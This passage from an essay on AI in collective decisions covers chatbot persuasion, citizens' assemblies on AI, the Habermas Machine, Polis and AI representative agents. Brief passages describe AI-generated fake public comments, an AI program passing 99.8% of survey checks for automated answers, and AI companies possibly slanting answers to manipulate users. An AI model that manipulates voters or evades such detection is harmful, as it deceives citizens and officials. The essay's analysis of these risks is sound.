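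Much of the case concerns persuasion in general. An analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Party loyalty, social identity and material circumstances shape most votes long before a campaign starts. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but people have no more time to read them.

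Evidence from those elections is consistent with this view. *Don't Panic (Yet)* reports that researchers in India examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. A British team confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election. Meta said AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections. Politicians and their supporters misled voters mostly with old methods, such as false statements and pictures taken out of context.

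But these counts measure fakes that strangers circulated, whereas Ruth asked a question and got a reasonable answer with a slight lean. The elections were also mostly contests between parties, where voters can rely on party loyalty more than they can in a ballot on AI caseworkers. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates.

They add that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, it would have left traces such as gaps between polls and results. Such gaps would reveal a large effect but could miss a small one. If 600 of the 20,000 voters in Ruth's town switched from no to yes, the yes vote would rise by three percentage points, which is about the margin of error of an ordinary poll. They accept this in general terms, saying that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones.

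Their paper is also out of date in one respect. It relied on studies in which language models were no more persuasive than the best existing messages, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments. The argument about attention still holds, because people in a survey experiment have already agreed to take part, whereas a campaign first has to get people's attention.

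Simon and Altay also defend persuasion itself. Societies use it to settle disputes and make collective decisions without force, so a public that nobody could persuade would be no more democratic. They concede that a chatbot often gives one answer where a search engine would list several sources, and that its false answers can sound as confident as its true ones. They had seen no evidence yet that chatbots crowd out authoritative news, but they accept that this might happen. They also can't rule out that AI companies will themselves manipulate users, whether for their own political reasons or to please politicians.

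The more recent paper, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), came out as a preprint in May, before peer review. It forecasts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. Most people will go on consuming little political news, and changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult. The word "durably" matters because a change in opinion that fades within a month is no threat to a town's long-term political culture, but can still affect a referendum held in the second week.

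The paper predicts larger effects elsewhere. AI makes it cheaper for groups with few resources to produce political material and to monitor others. In Ruth's town, this might help the caseworkers' union, which could match the vendor's leaflets without hiring an agency. But it would also help a small government that wants to watch its critics.

They also warn that a state that controls the development of AI may build its preferred narratives into the technology. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on open competition, because such a government would not have to win an argument in public. Citizens would get its version of events whenever they asked the AI a question. A company with enough of the market could do something similar, though a democracy has laws and rival companies to restrain it.

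### Whether scale, privacy and concentration change the case

Critics can accept everything in Schumpeter, Manin and Disch and still object that AI influence differs from what came before, even though each of its features has a precedent. National broadcasters reached millions of people from a single source, but their opponents could hear the programme. Canvassers have always talked to voters in private, but each could visit only so many houses in an evening. An AI provider can hold millions of private conversations at once, all under instructions set by a single company.

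The combination matters because, on all three accounts, shaped opinion is tolerable only if rivals can respond to it, and they can't respond to an answer that only Pete has seen. If most political influence took this form, the difference would become one of kind rather than degree. The town would still have a free press, a union and regular elections, but public debate would address arguments that fewer and fewer voters had relied on.

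Russell, Sachan and colleagues (2026) identify seven ways in which AI could damage social and political institutions, including by narrowing public debate, hardening individual beliefs and making it difficult to hold anyone accountable for opaque systems. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to writing, print, markets and representative democracy. The comparison supports the claim that AI influence has precedents, but it gives less support to the claim that this influence will be harmless because, as the essay notes, many of these technologies transformed societies for good and ill.

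Simon and Altay reply to most of this. On privacy, they argue that few influences are more private or persistent than a spouse's, yet they find limited evidence that people change their politics to match a partner's. On scale, they note that people still come across opposing views offline and by accident online, so a chatbot's answer is seldom the last they hear on a subject. On concentration, they expect that users, journalists and regulators would notice all but the subtlest manipulation by a company, and that this would hurt the company.

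The comparison with marriage is weaker than it looks. People tend to choose partners who already share their politics, which leaves little to change. The research also concerns settled political views, and Ruth had no settled view on AI caseworkers. The reply about concentration is better, and the Princeton audit of ChatGPT supports it. The researchers found a slight tilt towards each user's own party, which suggests that outsiders can find subtle patterns if they look. But few towns will have anyone checking the answers before a local vote.

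More often, correction would come after the vote, so it matters a great deal whether the town can reverse its decision. Suppose residents learn a year later that the chatbots' answers had favoured the agents. If the council kept ten caseworkers and signed a two-year contract, its opponents could win the next election and rebuild the office. If it dismissed all forty, gave up the building and signed for fifteen years, the caseworkers could punish the council at that election but would not get back the service they had voted to keep.

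## The case for citizens' assemblies protected from outside influence

Supporters of citizens' assemblies want to catch a mistake like this before the council signs anything. Ruth's town could choose fifty residents by lottery, pay them to spend three weekends studying the evidence, and ask them whether AI agents should replace the caseworkers.

A small staff can publish every document that an assembly's fifty members read and film every witness they hear, so that outsiders can check for bias. Nobody can check what chatbots tell 20,000 voters. Arguments that would otherwise have stayed private are also discussed openly. If Pete repeats what his chatbot told him about the agents, the woman across the table can disagree, and the caseworkers' union can respond when it gives evidence.

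### From the lottery to the official reply

Organisers begin by inviting people at random. For a panel on AI in early 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry sent 16,200 letters and got 1,170 volunteers, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers then chose sixty volunteers to meet quotas, including ones for region, language, age, sex and socioeconomic situation. Worse-off people volunteer less often, so half the letters went to them, and each panel member received 320 euros and free childcare if needed.

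A campaigner who invents a thousand residents gains little at this stage, because the organisers contact people first. AI could still affect who accepts. People who enjoy using chatbots may be more willing to spend three weekends discussing them, and quotas for age and education won't correct for that. Organisers could ask volunteers what they think of AI and balance the group accordingly. A Swiss assembly held in November 2025 came close to this. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the EPFL AI Center at a technical university in Lausanne, reports that the centre sent a questionnaire about AI with its invitations, but that the draw balanced age, sex, education and political position, not opinions about AI.

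Members next need shared information, usually in a briefing pack. If an official has a chatbot draft it, any slant reaches all fifty members. The town could have the vendor and the union check the draft, then publish it with its sources and a note of any AI use. The Belgian organisers avoided an opening lecture because they thought it would frame the subject. They started from members' own impressions and showed them fifteen AI applications. Showing the applications also framed the subject, because a working product's benefits are easier to see than its drawbacks.

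After the briefing, the town will want to hear from a witness who understands the agents, and that person may well work for the firm that sells them. A fair procedure would let each side nominate the same number of witnesses, make them declare their interests, and allow members to call others. A witness can have a chatbot write her testimony, but she still has to answer questions about it in person.

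Most of the work happens in small groups, where a facilitator keeps talkative members from taking over. Members can use AI on their phones, and it can also be part of the software that records what they say. The Swiss members reported deliberating without AI. In Belgium, the organisers had a language model summarise transcripts of some discussions and compared the results with the facilitators' notes. The summaries largely matched the notes, though a few left out details. Such omissions could matter if they always affected the same side, so the notes and the members' own corrections remain a useful check. Some researchers would go further and use an AI mediator to draft statements for the group.

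Complete isolation is impractical. The Belgian members went home for about a month between weekend sessions, and nobody could have stopped them from asking a chatbot about what they had heard. Organisers can keep members' names private so that lobbyists can't target them, and can ask members to share whatever they read at home with the assembly. A research desk could then check it and give everyone the same written response.

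In the last stage, members vote on their recommendations. The Swiss assembly edited its proposals on a large screen in front of everyone, which makes it hard to slip in a phrase that nobody discussed. The Belgian panel voted on each message and published its members' objections. A secret ballot would add some protection against pressure inside the room.

After the assembly votes, its recommendations go to the officials who can act on them, who may ignore them or have an AI system summarize them in one page. The usual safeguard is for these officials to promise, before the assembly's members are chosen by lottery, that they will answer each recommendation in writing and give reasons for any they reject.

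### Assemblies that have dealt with AI

The largest of the recent examples ended in November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, roughly a democracy's ability to withstand threats and crises. AI was one of several topics.

| | Belgian panel | Swiss assembly | European panel |
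|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | About 150 |
| Time | Three weekends, February to April 2024 | Two weekends, November 2025 | Three sessions of three days, September to November 2026 |
| Question | How AI should develop in Europe, and what to focus on over the next five years | What people in French-speaking Switzerland fear and expect from AI, and what to do about it | How to strengthen democratic resilience |
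| Result | 9 key messages | 20 proposals | 23 recommendations |
| Source | Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union | EPFL AI Center | The Brussels Times |

The Belgian members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and wanted several European companies to grow so that a few foreign firms would not control the technology. They were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes as a low risk, and asked for a stricter classification, but negotiators had already settled the text. The members said they expected decision-makers to follow up on their work. Their report appeared in May 2024, too early to include any official reply.

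The Swiss proposals include a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI providers and users, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. A research centre organised the assembly, and no public authority commissioned the proposals. The centre calls them a working basis for further debate.

The European panel had a more definite recipient. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, the panel's recommendations on information and technology call for trustworthy information, safe online spaces and education that helps people recognise manipulation. The Commission says only that they will inform its work on democratic resilience. Magyar Nemzet's *Amikor nem csak a politikusok döntenek* (2026) claimed before the last session that decision-makers could no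 longer ignore what the panel voted for. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* (2026) more accurately notes that handing over recommendations does not by itself create rules.

These recommendations would not help Ruth's council much. "Help people without replacing them" counts against dismissing forty caseworkers, but it doesn't settle how many weeks of waiting the council should accept to save their jobs. Broad questions let members ask for more training, research and protection without deciding what to give up. The Belgian panel acknowledged that it had not reached a fully developed view on taxes, work and economic power, and proposed a separate panel on them. An assembly on an AI trade-off would need a narrower question, and its members would need to be told the drawbacks of each option.

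Ireland has used assemblies more than most countries, but has apparently not called one on AI. Its parliamentary committee on AI asked for one in December 2025, among the 85 recommendations listed in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025), and again in June 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan of Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, argued in the party's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that past assemblies had created momentum for action on difficult questions.

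The government has so far turned to bodies other than a citizens' assembly. In October, The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported plans for a committee of ministers under the prime minister, Micheál Martin. Martin also spoke of a forum with trade unions and other interested groups to discuss AI and jobs, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). An Irish citizens' assembly requires resolutions of both houses of parliament, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). On 3 November, The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026) reported that Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly, this time specifically on AI's trade-offs.

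### Why a lottery is harder to flood than a consultation

Ruth's council already has a consultation page, which is much cheaper than three weekends with fifty people, but the council can't tell who wrote the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments. People who tried to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew his comments, but a lobbyist would have left them in place.

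New York's attorney general found in 2021 that about 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal US net neutrality rules were fake. Investigators could spot many of them because they repeated the same phrases, a clue that AI removes by wording each comment differently. The *Los Angeles Times* has since reported that more than 20,000 comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California came through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. The regional air board rejected the plan. When its staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the board.

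An official reading such comments may mistake an invented resident for a real one, or dismiss Ruth, who is real and sincerely supports the agents, because her comment sounds like a chatbot.

Online surveys have a similar weakness. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an AI program that filled in surveys while posing as a person with a particular background. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he reported that it passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to detect careless or automated answers. His result shows that a determined person could fake survey responses, but it doesn't measure how many people have done so. The evidence that real respondents use AI is better. About a third of the participants whom Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero questioned on Prolific, a commercial survey platform, said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

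To get an invented person into an assembly, someone would have to put her on the address list before the draw, hope she is picked, and then send a real person to impersonate her for three weekends. The European Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe* explains that recruiters for the European panel went door to door in randomly chosen places. Recruiting and meeting people in person makes fraud expensive in a way that no test of written text can. A survey that draws its sample from addresses shares part of this advantage, but its organisers can't see who completes the form, or whether it is a person at all.

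An assembly can easily lose this advantage through the background material its members receive. The Commission ran an open online debate alongside its panel, and Magyar Nemzet reports that the results went to the panel's members as background material. If someone had flooded the debate with AI-generated posts, the 150 carefully verified citizens on the panel might have mistaken them for public opinion. This is a risk in the design, and no one has shown that such flooding happened.

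A verified sample can also be unrepresentative of the public. Only 177 of the 7,000 people invited to the Swiss assembly, about 2.5%, said they were willing and available. Of these volunteers, 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire, and a smaller share placed themselves on the political right. The final draw brought the university-educated share down to 37.5%. But quotas correct only for what organisers measure. The Belgian members rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5 before hearing any evidence, which suggests that people with little interest in the subject did not take part.

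Even a perfect lottery can draw a small group whose majority disagrees with the town's. Suppose 51% of the town wants to keep the caseworkers and the council draws fifty people at random. Nearly two times in five, most of the fifty will favour the agents. An assembly is therefore a bad way to find out which side would win a close vote. Its recommendations deserve attention because of the reasons its members give and the time they had to examine them.

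### Influence from inside the room

An assembly member chosen by lottery is a real person, but she may still have formed her opinion with a chatbot's help. In the earlier example, chatbot answers changed 600 votes out of 20,000, or 3%. A representative group of fifty would on average include one or two of those voters, so chatbots would have swayed about the same share of the group as of the town. Discussion may correct this, because other members and the witnesses can supply what the chatbots left out. But if everyone has read much the same answer, a missing consideration such as the right of appeal may not occur to anyone until a witness raises it.

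That gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the witnesses. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which had organised the event, led the Swiss assembly's first expert session and spoke again on the second day. His first talk covered Swiss AI initiatives. The members later recommended secure funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients, along with Apertus, a Swiss AI project. This doesn't show that he steered them, since 57% of respondents in a survey before the assembly already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, while only 10% trusted technology companies. The members also gave the EPFL team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But that score measures whether they felt the process was fair, and people rarely notice when a witness has been left out.

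Belgium's panel had a similar problem. An employee of Microsoft, which sells AI products, sat on the committee that oversaw it, and two more were among the guest speakers and experts consulted. Academics, officials and other companies also took part, so Microsoft did not control the evidence. The town could still be stricter by letting the vendor testify but keeping it off any committee that shapes the process.

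Members of both assemblies came to see AI more favourably. Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although their report cites an estimate that 7% of jobs will disappear. The Swiss organisers also found a statistically significant shift towards a more favourable view. Perhaps members learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or perhaps they were influenced by spending several days with people who work on AI. Neither assembly had a comparison group to help separate these explanations.

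Deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is better suited to the task. Researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. The result is the change in members' individual opinions, so the group does not have to agree on recommendations. In the United States in 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought together more than 500 registered voters and also surveyed a control group that did not take part. Comparing the two groups showed how much the event as a whole changed participants' opinions. Measuring the effect of the organisers' choices would require a further comparison, with different experts or briefings.

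A similar experiment could test whether keeping chatbots out makes a difference. The organisers would draw one pool of members, assign them at random to groups with and without access to chatbots, and give every group the same witnesses. They would then compare what members knew, which arguments they considered and how they voted. They would need many groups, because people who talk to each other influence each other, which makes two groups of 25 closer to two independent observations than to fifty. None of the three assemblies on AI made this comparison, and no well-known trial has. The case for excluding chatbots therefore rests on general worries about them, not on evidence that assemblies without them reach better conclusions.

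### Whether the rest of the town should defer

Suppose the fifty members recommend the agents by 31 votes to 19. The caseworker, who was not selected, might ask why she should accept the opinion of 31 neighbours. The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020).

The lottery is supposed to produce a group that resembles the town. The members then spend three weekends learning things the rest of the town hasn't, and if the process works, some of them change their minds, so their opinions no longer resemble the town's. The caseworker can't assume that the majority decided as she would have after the same three weekends, because she might have ended up among the 19. She also can't vote the members out, as she could a councillor. If she must simply accept their conclusion, she is deferring blindly, much like Pete with his chatbot, and Lafont considers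 blind deference incompatible with governing oneself.

The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren reply that deference need not be blind. Nobody can study every public question, so citizens have to decide whom to trust. An assembly's members aren't running for office and usually have nothing to sell. If 45 of the 50 agreed after hearing both sides, the caseworker would have some reason to think the evidence was strong. Trusting the assembly works better for facts than for values. She might trust the members' finding that the agents make few errors but still reject their view of what her job is worth.

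The simplest answer is to keep the assembly advisory. Lafont accepts assemblies in this role, in which she thinks they can warn the public about problems it has overlooked, or challenge a majority by showing that people who examined an issue reached a different conclusion. But an advisory assembly depends on reaching the public. The Belgian organisers invited journalists every weekend and very few came, so most Belgians had no opportunity to be persuaded or to object.

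The town could also hold its referendum after the assembly has reported, so that everyone has the final say. Irish voters legalised abortion in 2018 by about two to one, after an assembly had recommended changing the law. In 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments that followed an assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the proposed wording. These cases suggest that voters don't always do what an assembly recommends. In Oregon, panels of about twenty randomly selected voters have examined some ballot measures. Each panel wrote a page of findings and arguments for and against the measure for the official voters' pamphlet. John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the panel's page on a 2010 sentencing measure became less likely to support it.

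A binding assembly would best shield the decision from chatbots but is most exposed to Lafont's objection. An advisory assembly addresses the objection by returning the decision to the council or to 20,000 voters, who are as open to AI influence as before. If they see the assembly's published reasons, they could at least compare them with chatbots' answers. The town could post a printed copy of the reasons to every household with the ballot papers, since many residents may otherwise know the assembly's work only through a chatbot's summary.

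## The case for using AI to improve collective decisions

A society wants equal votes, mass participation and careful deliberation, but arrangements that secure two of these tend to sacrifice the third. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, calls this a trilemma. In a town of 20,000 voters, for example, an assembly can give fifty residents three weekends to think about an issue, while the other voters think about it little more than they did before. All 20,000 can take part in a referendum, but they only have to mark a ballot paper.

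Some researchers think AI could ease the trilemma. Much of the cost of deliberation comes from paying staff to read contributions, summarise them and keep the discussion civil. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that language models can do this work at little extra cost for each additional participant. An AI mediator might also find options that the ballot leaves out, such as having AI agents handle routine claims and caseworkers handle the rest. A bolder proposal is to give each citizen an AI representative, a software agent that speaks, bargains or votes for her.

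### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Its developers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants never talk to each other. Like a human mediator who meets each side separately, the system collects everyone's views privately and proposes something they might all accept.

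Suppose Ruth, Omar, Helen, Pete and the caseworker use it to discuss the benefits office. Each spends five minutes writing a paragraph of opinion. A language model then drafts perhaps 32 group statements that combine the five opinions in different ways. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system counts the predicted rankings like ballots in a ranked-choice election, weighting each person equally and applying a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

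Up to this point, the election is simulated. The five now read the leading drafts, rank them themselves, and criticize the winner. The caseworker might object that it leaves out the right of appeal. The models use the criticisms to write new drafts, which the group ranks. Everyone then chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The procedure takes about fifteen minutes.

The follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. The system's fairness therefore depends on how well the second model predicts each person's ranking. Language models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. If the model interprets Omar's polished paragraph better than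 Pete's two sentences, the ballot it predicts for Omar will be more accurate than Pete's. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions and letting them correct any mistakes.

### What happened in the experiments

The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group served as the mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for good statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

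Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers measured it as the gap between the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so exposure to other views was probably not the cause. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged to a similar extent when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The convergence may therefore have come from mediation, whether by a human or an AI.

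The machine does not check facts, so a group could converge on a false belief, such as Helen's belief that every caseworker will get another job. Critics also question whether agreement should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of citizens reasoning freely together. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without sharing every view in it.

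Minority opinions were reasonably well represented. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and an analysis of the texts found that the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. This rose to 36% in the revised statements, probably because dissenters had criticised the first ones. Ordinary AI summaries seem to represent minorities less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on 3,000 opinions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. A council that pastes residents' comments into a chatbot can't assume that the summary will be as fair as the Habermas Machine's statements.

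### How Polis finds agreement among thousands

Participants do much less on Polis, an older platform. A resident types a short statement, such as "A person should check every refusal", and other residents vote on it. The software groups people who voted alike, then looks for statements that are popular with people who otherwise disagree. In Ruth's town, it might find that one group wants faster payments and another wants to save jobs, but that both want a person to check every refusal.

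Finland's innovation agency, Sitra, used Polis in 2024 for a national consultation that more than 18,000 people joined. The OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) included it in a review of 50 uses of AI in public participation across 22 countries. The review sorts them into nine types, of which the most common are analysing comments, answering questions through chatbots and translating. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time staff needed to analyse responses to a consultation. These examples show that governments use these tools and save time with them, but they are little evidence of whether the decisions got better.

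A Polis vote records that a resident agrees with a statement but not why. The statements both groups agree on may also be the least informative, since nobody would oppose "The agents should be accurate". To decide, the council needs to know how many weeks residents would be willing to wait if it saved a caseworker's job.

The published experiments on the Habermas Machine used groups of about five, and Tessler and colleagues warn in their follow-up that seeking the endorsement of thousands could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make it easier to notice where an objection had disappeared.

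*Habermolt* (2026) describes another line of research, generative social choice, which uses language models to produce a short list of statements rather than a single one. The list represents a population's opinions in proportion to their support, with mathematical guarantees. Roughly, if fifty residents get five statements, any ten who share a view should find it in one of the statements. The list would make the caseworkers' case harder for the council to overlook, though it would not tell the council what to do.

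### Whether AI can help losers accept a result

Mediation won't always produce agreement, so the town may still have to outvote somebody. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side of a decision to accept it as legitimate. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Before the vote, an AI system interviewed about half of them aloud for 45 minutes.

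After voting, about half of the participants explored a chart of the people who had given interviews. A language model had estimated from each interview how strongly that person would support the proposal, and participants could click on a profile to hear the person talk about their life. All 181 participants then learned that the decision had gone against them. Those who had used the chart trusted the outcome more than those who had not, by 0.71 standard deviations, a large effect for a study of this kind. Their opinions of the policies did not measurably change.

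But the researchers had invented the results so that everyone would lose, and they selected the profiles to match. A supporter of the higher wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, while an opponent saw the reverse. Some participants suspected the percentages were fake, but hearing their own recordings among the others reassured them.

This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing. It also shows that genuine voices can raise trust in a result that no majority chose, so a decision can feel fair without being legitimate. A council could use the same chart to make a rigged vote more acceptable. To deserve people's trust, the council would have to let outsiders check the count and the choice of profiles. The comparison group saw only the result, so a printed page of reasons from the winning side might have helped as well.

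### Agents that speak and vote for citizens

A mediator still needs people to write, read and come back for the next round. An AI representative would do most of that for them. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine an agent that learns a citizen's views from her past votes and her conversations with it. At first it might only advise her. Later, if she authorised it, it could vote on her behalf when her position was clear and ask her when it was not.

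Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions, with more choices than yes or no, because no voter would have to study them all. Schneier and Sanders even describe a legislature of millions of agents that debate and vote on laws. They think agents would also improve equality, because poorer people vote less often and an agent would reduce the effort. But they warn that an agent could misread its owner, favour the company that built it or be hacked. Citizens might also get worse at democracy through lack of practice, or start to believe the agent's account of what they want.

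*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) calls such agents digital twins and suggests building them for political parties as well as for individuals. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) starts from a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part. It asks whether AI representatives of those who didn't vote could make up for low turnout. But some people abstain on purpose, and an agent that votes for people who never asked it to may not represent them.

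Designers would also have to decide what representing someone means. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an agent that votes as its owner would from one that acts in her long-term interest, even against her stated wishes. The first kind would struggle to vote as Ruth would on AI caseworkers, because she had no opinion on them until she asked a chatbot. The second kind would avoid that difficulty by judging what was good for her, but she would then be deferring to it much as Pete defers to his chatbot.

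### The DeepMind study of AI representatives

The most detailed test so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind study. Each agent in the study interviews a person about a topic and then represents that person in a text discussion with other agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and after each round a separate model, the Policy Writer, revises a draft of the policy.

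The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, using invented people whose backgrounds a language model had written. Every discussion ended at the earliest point the rules allowed, and the invented people were readily satisfied with the result. Because agreement came too easily, the researchers switched to a task in which some people had to lose out, dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data and giving people ownership of their data.

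They then ran 5,947 simulated discussions to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one wanted by the person the agent represented. If she wanted to split it 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

Agents had more influence if their owners told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences as numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models tested, and agents on Mistral Large had less. With almost 6,000 discussions, even small effects can be statistically significant,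 so these results show that influence was unequal, but not that the inequality was large.

The finding weakens the hope that agents will make political voice more equal. In a town meeting, confident people talk more. With agents, a resident could gain influence by choosing a better model or telling her agent to be stubborn, and once this became known, everyone would have a reason to do it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to study the related problem of how people decide what to reveal to their agents when they want to influence a group. A fixed message length and a random speaking order would remove some of the advantages. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets but have not tested them.

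In the last part of the study, 746 people each tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety, and a model wrote the final budget in all three. The participants were recruited online, with quotas to match the US population.

| Process | What the participant did | Who else took part | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued for her own priorities | Four AI agents playing invented people | 7.6 |
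| AI representative | Gave an interview, then let an agent argue for her | Other AI agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview | Nobody; the model worked from her interview and four invented ones | 6.1 |

People generally felt that their agents had represented them accurately, and they rated being represented by an agent about as fair as direct discussion. One complained that her agent had been "steamrolled". The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, as measured by a longer questionnaire. On the ten-point scale in the table, they closed only about half.

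Participants in the study never talked to one another. In "direct discussion", a person debated four AI agents, so Ruth's council can't use the scores to judge whether residents would prefer agents to a meeting with their neighbours. When the researchers posed that choice as a hypothetical, participants split evenly.

Participants' own preferred budgets also changed, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. These averages count movement in any direction, so they don't show that the agents pushed everyone the same way, and some people would probably have given a slightly different answer the second time anyway. But they do suggest that people represented by an agent may still change their views on AI policy after hearing only from machines.

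### Why the output should not bind

In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) support using AI to help a public understand itself but call its use for binding decisions "dangerously misguided". They argue that a public's will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it. A poll, a Polis map and an AI-written statement would each give a different picture of opinion in Ruth's town, and all three could be reasonable. Which picture the council sees depends partly on the designers' choices, such as whether to look for common ground or for the sharpest disagreements.

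They therefore compare these tools to a compass, which helps travellers find their way, rather than a surveyor's marker, which fixes a point. A town council can use a tool's output to start a debate, but if it treats that output as the town's decision, nobody is left to object that the question was badly framed. They also warn that officials could use such a tool to justify a decision they had already made.

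Schneier and Sanders might reply that elections also give an imperfect picture of what people want, yet their results are binding. The reply has some force, but a voter who marks a ballot has at least performed the act that gives the result its authority. If an agent predicts that she would have voted yes, she may have done nothing. An advisory role also leaves room to correct errors. The town's assembly could start from a Polis map and decide for itself what the map had missed, which might be one of the eleven uses McKinney describes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies*.

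### Who would agree to take part

AI can widen participation only if people are willing to use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and moderating discussion. They randomly described each task as the work of either an AI system or a human. People were less interested in joining a discussion if AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty.

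The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw its benefits. This might not distort the result much on most subjects, but in a consultation on whether AI agents should replace caseworkers, the residents with the strongest doubts about AI are the most likely to stay away. If the council then announced that participants favoured the agents, the caseworkers could fairly question whether those participants represented residents as a whole.

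These answers were about imagined events, and people may feel differently after trying a tool. Participants in the DeepMind study were fairly satisfied, but they had volunteered, and those with more experience of AI were more satisfied. The town could offer a human facilitator and paper forms alongside the software. That would cost more, but the council could then compare the two groups' conclusions.

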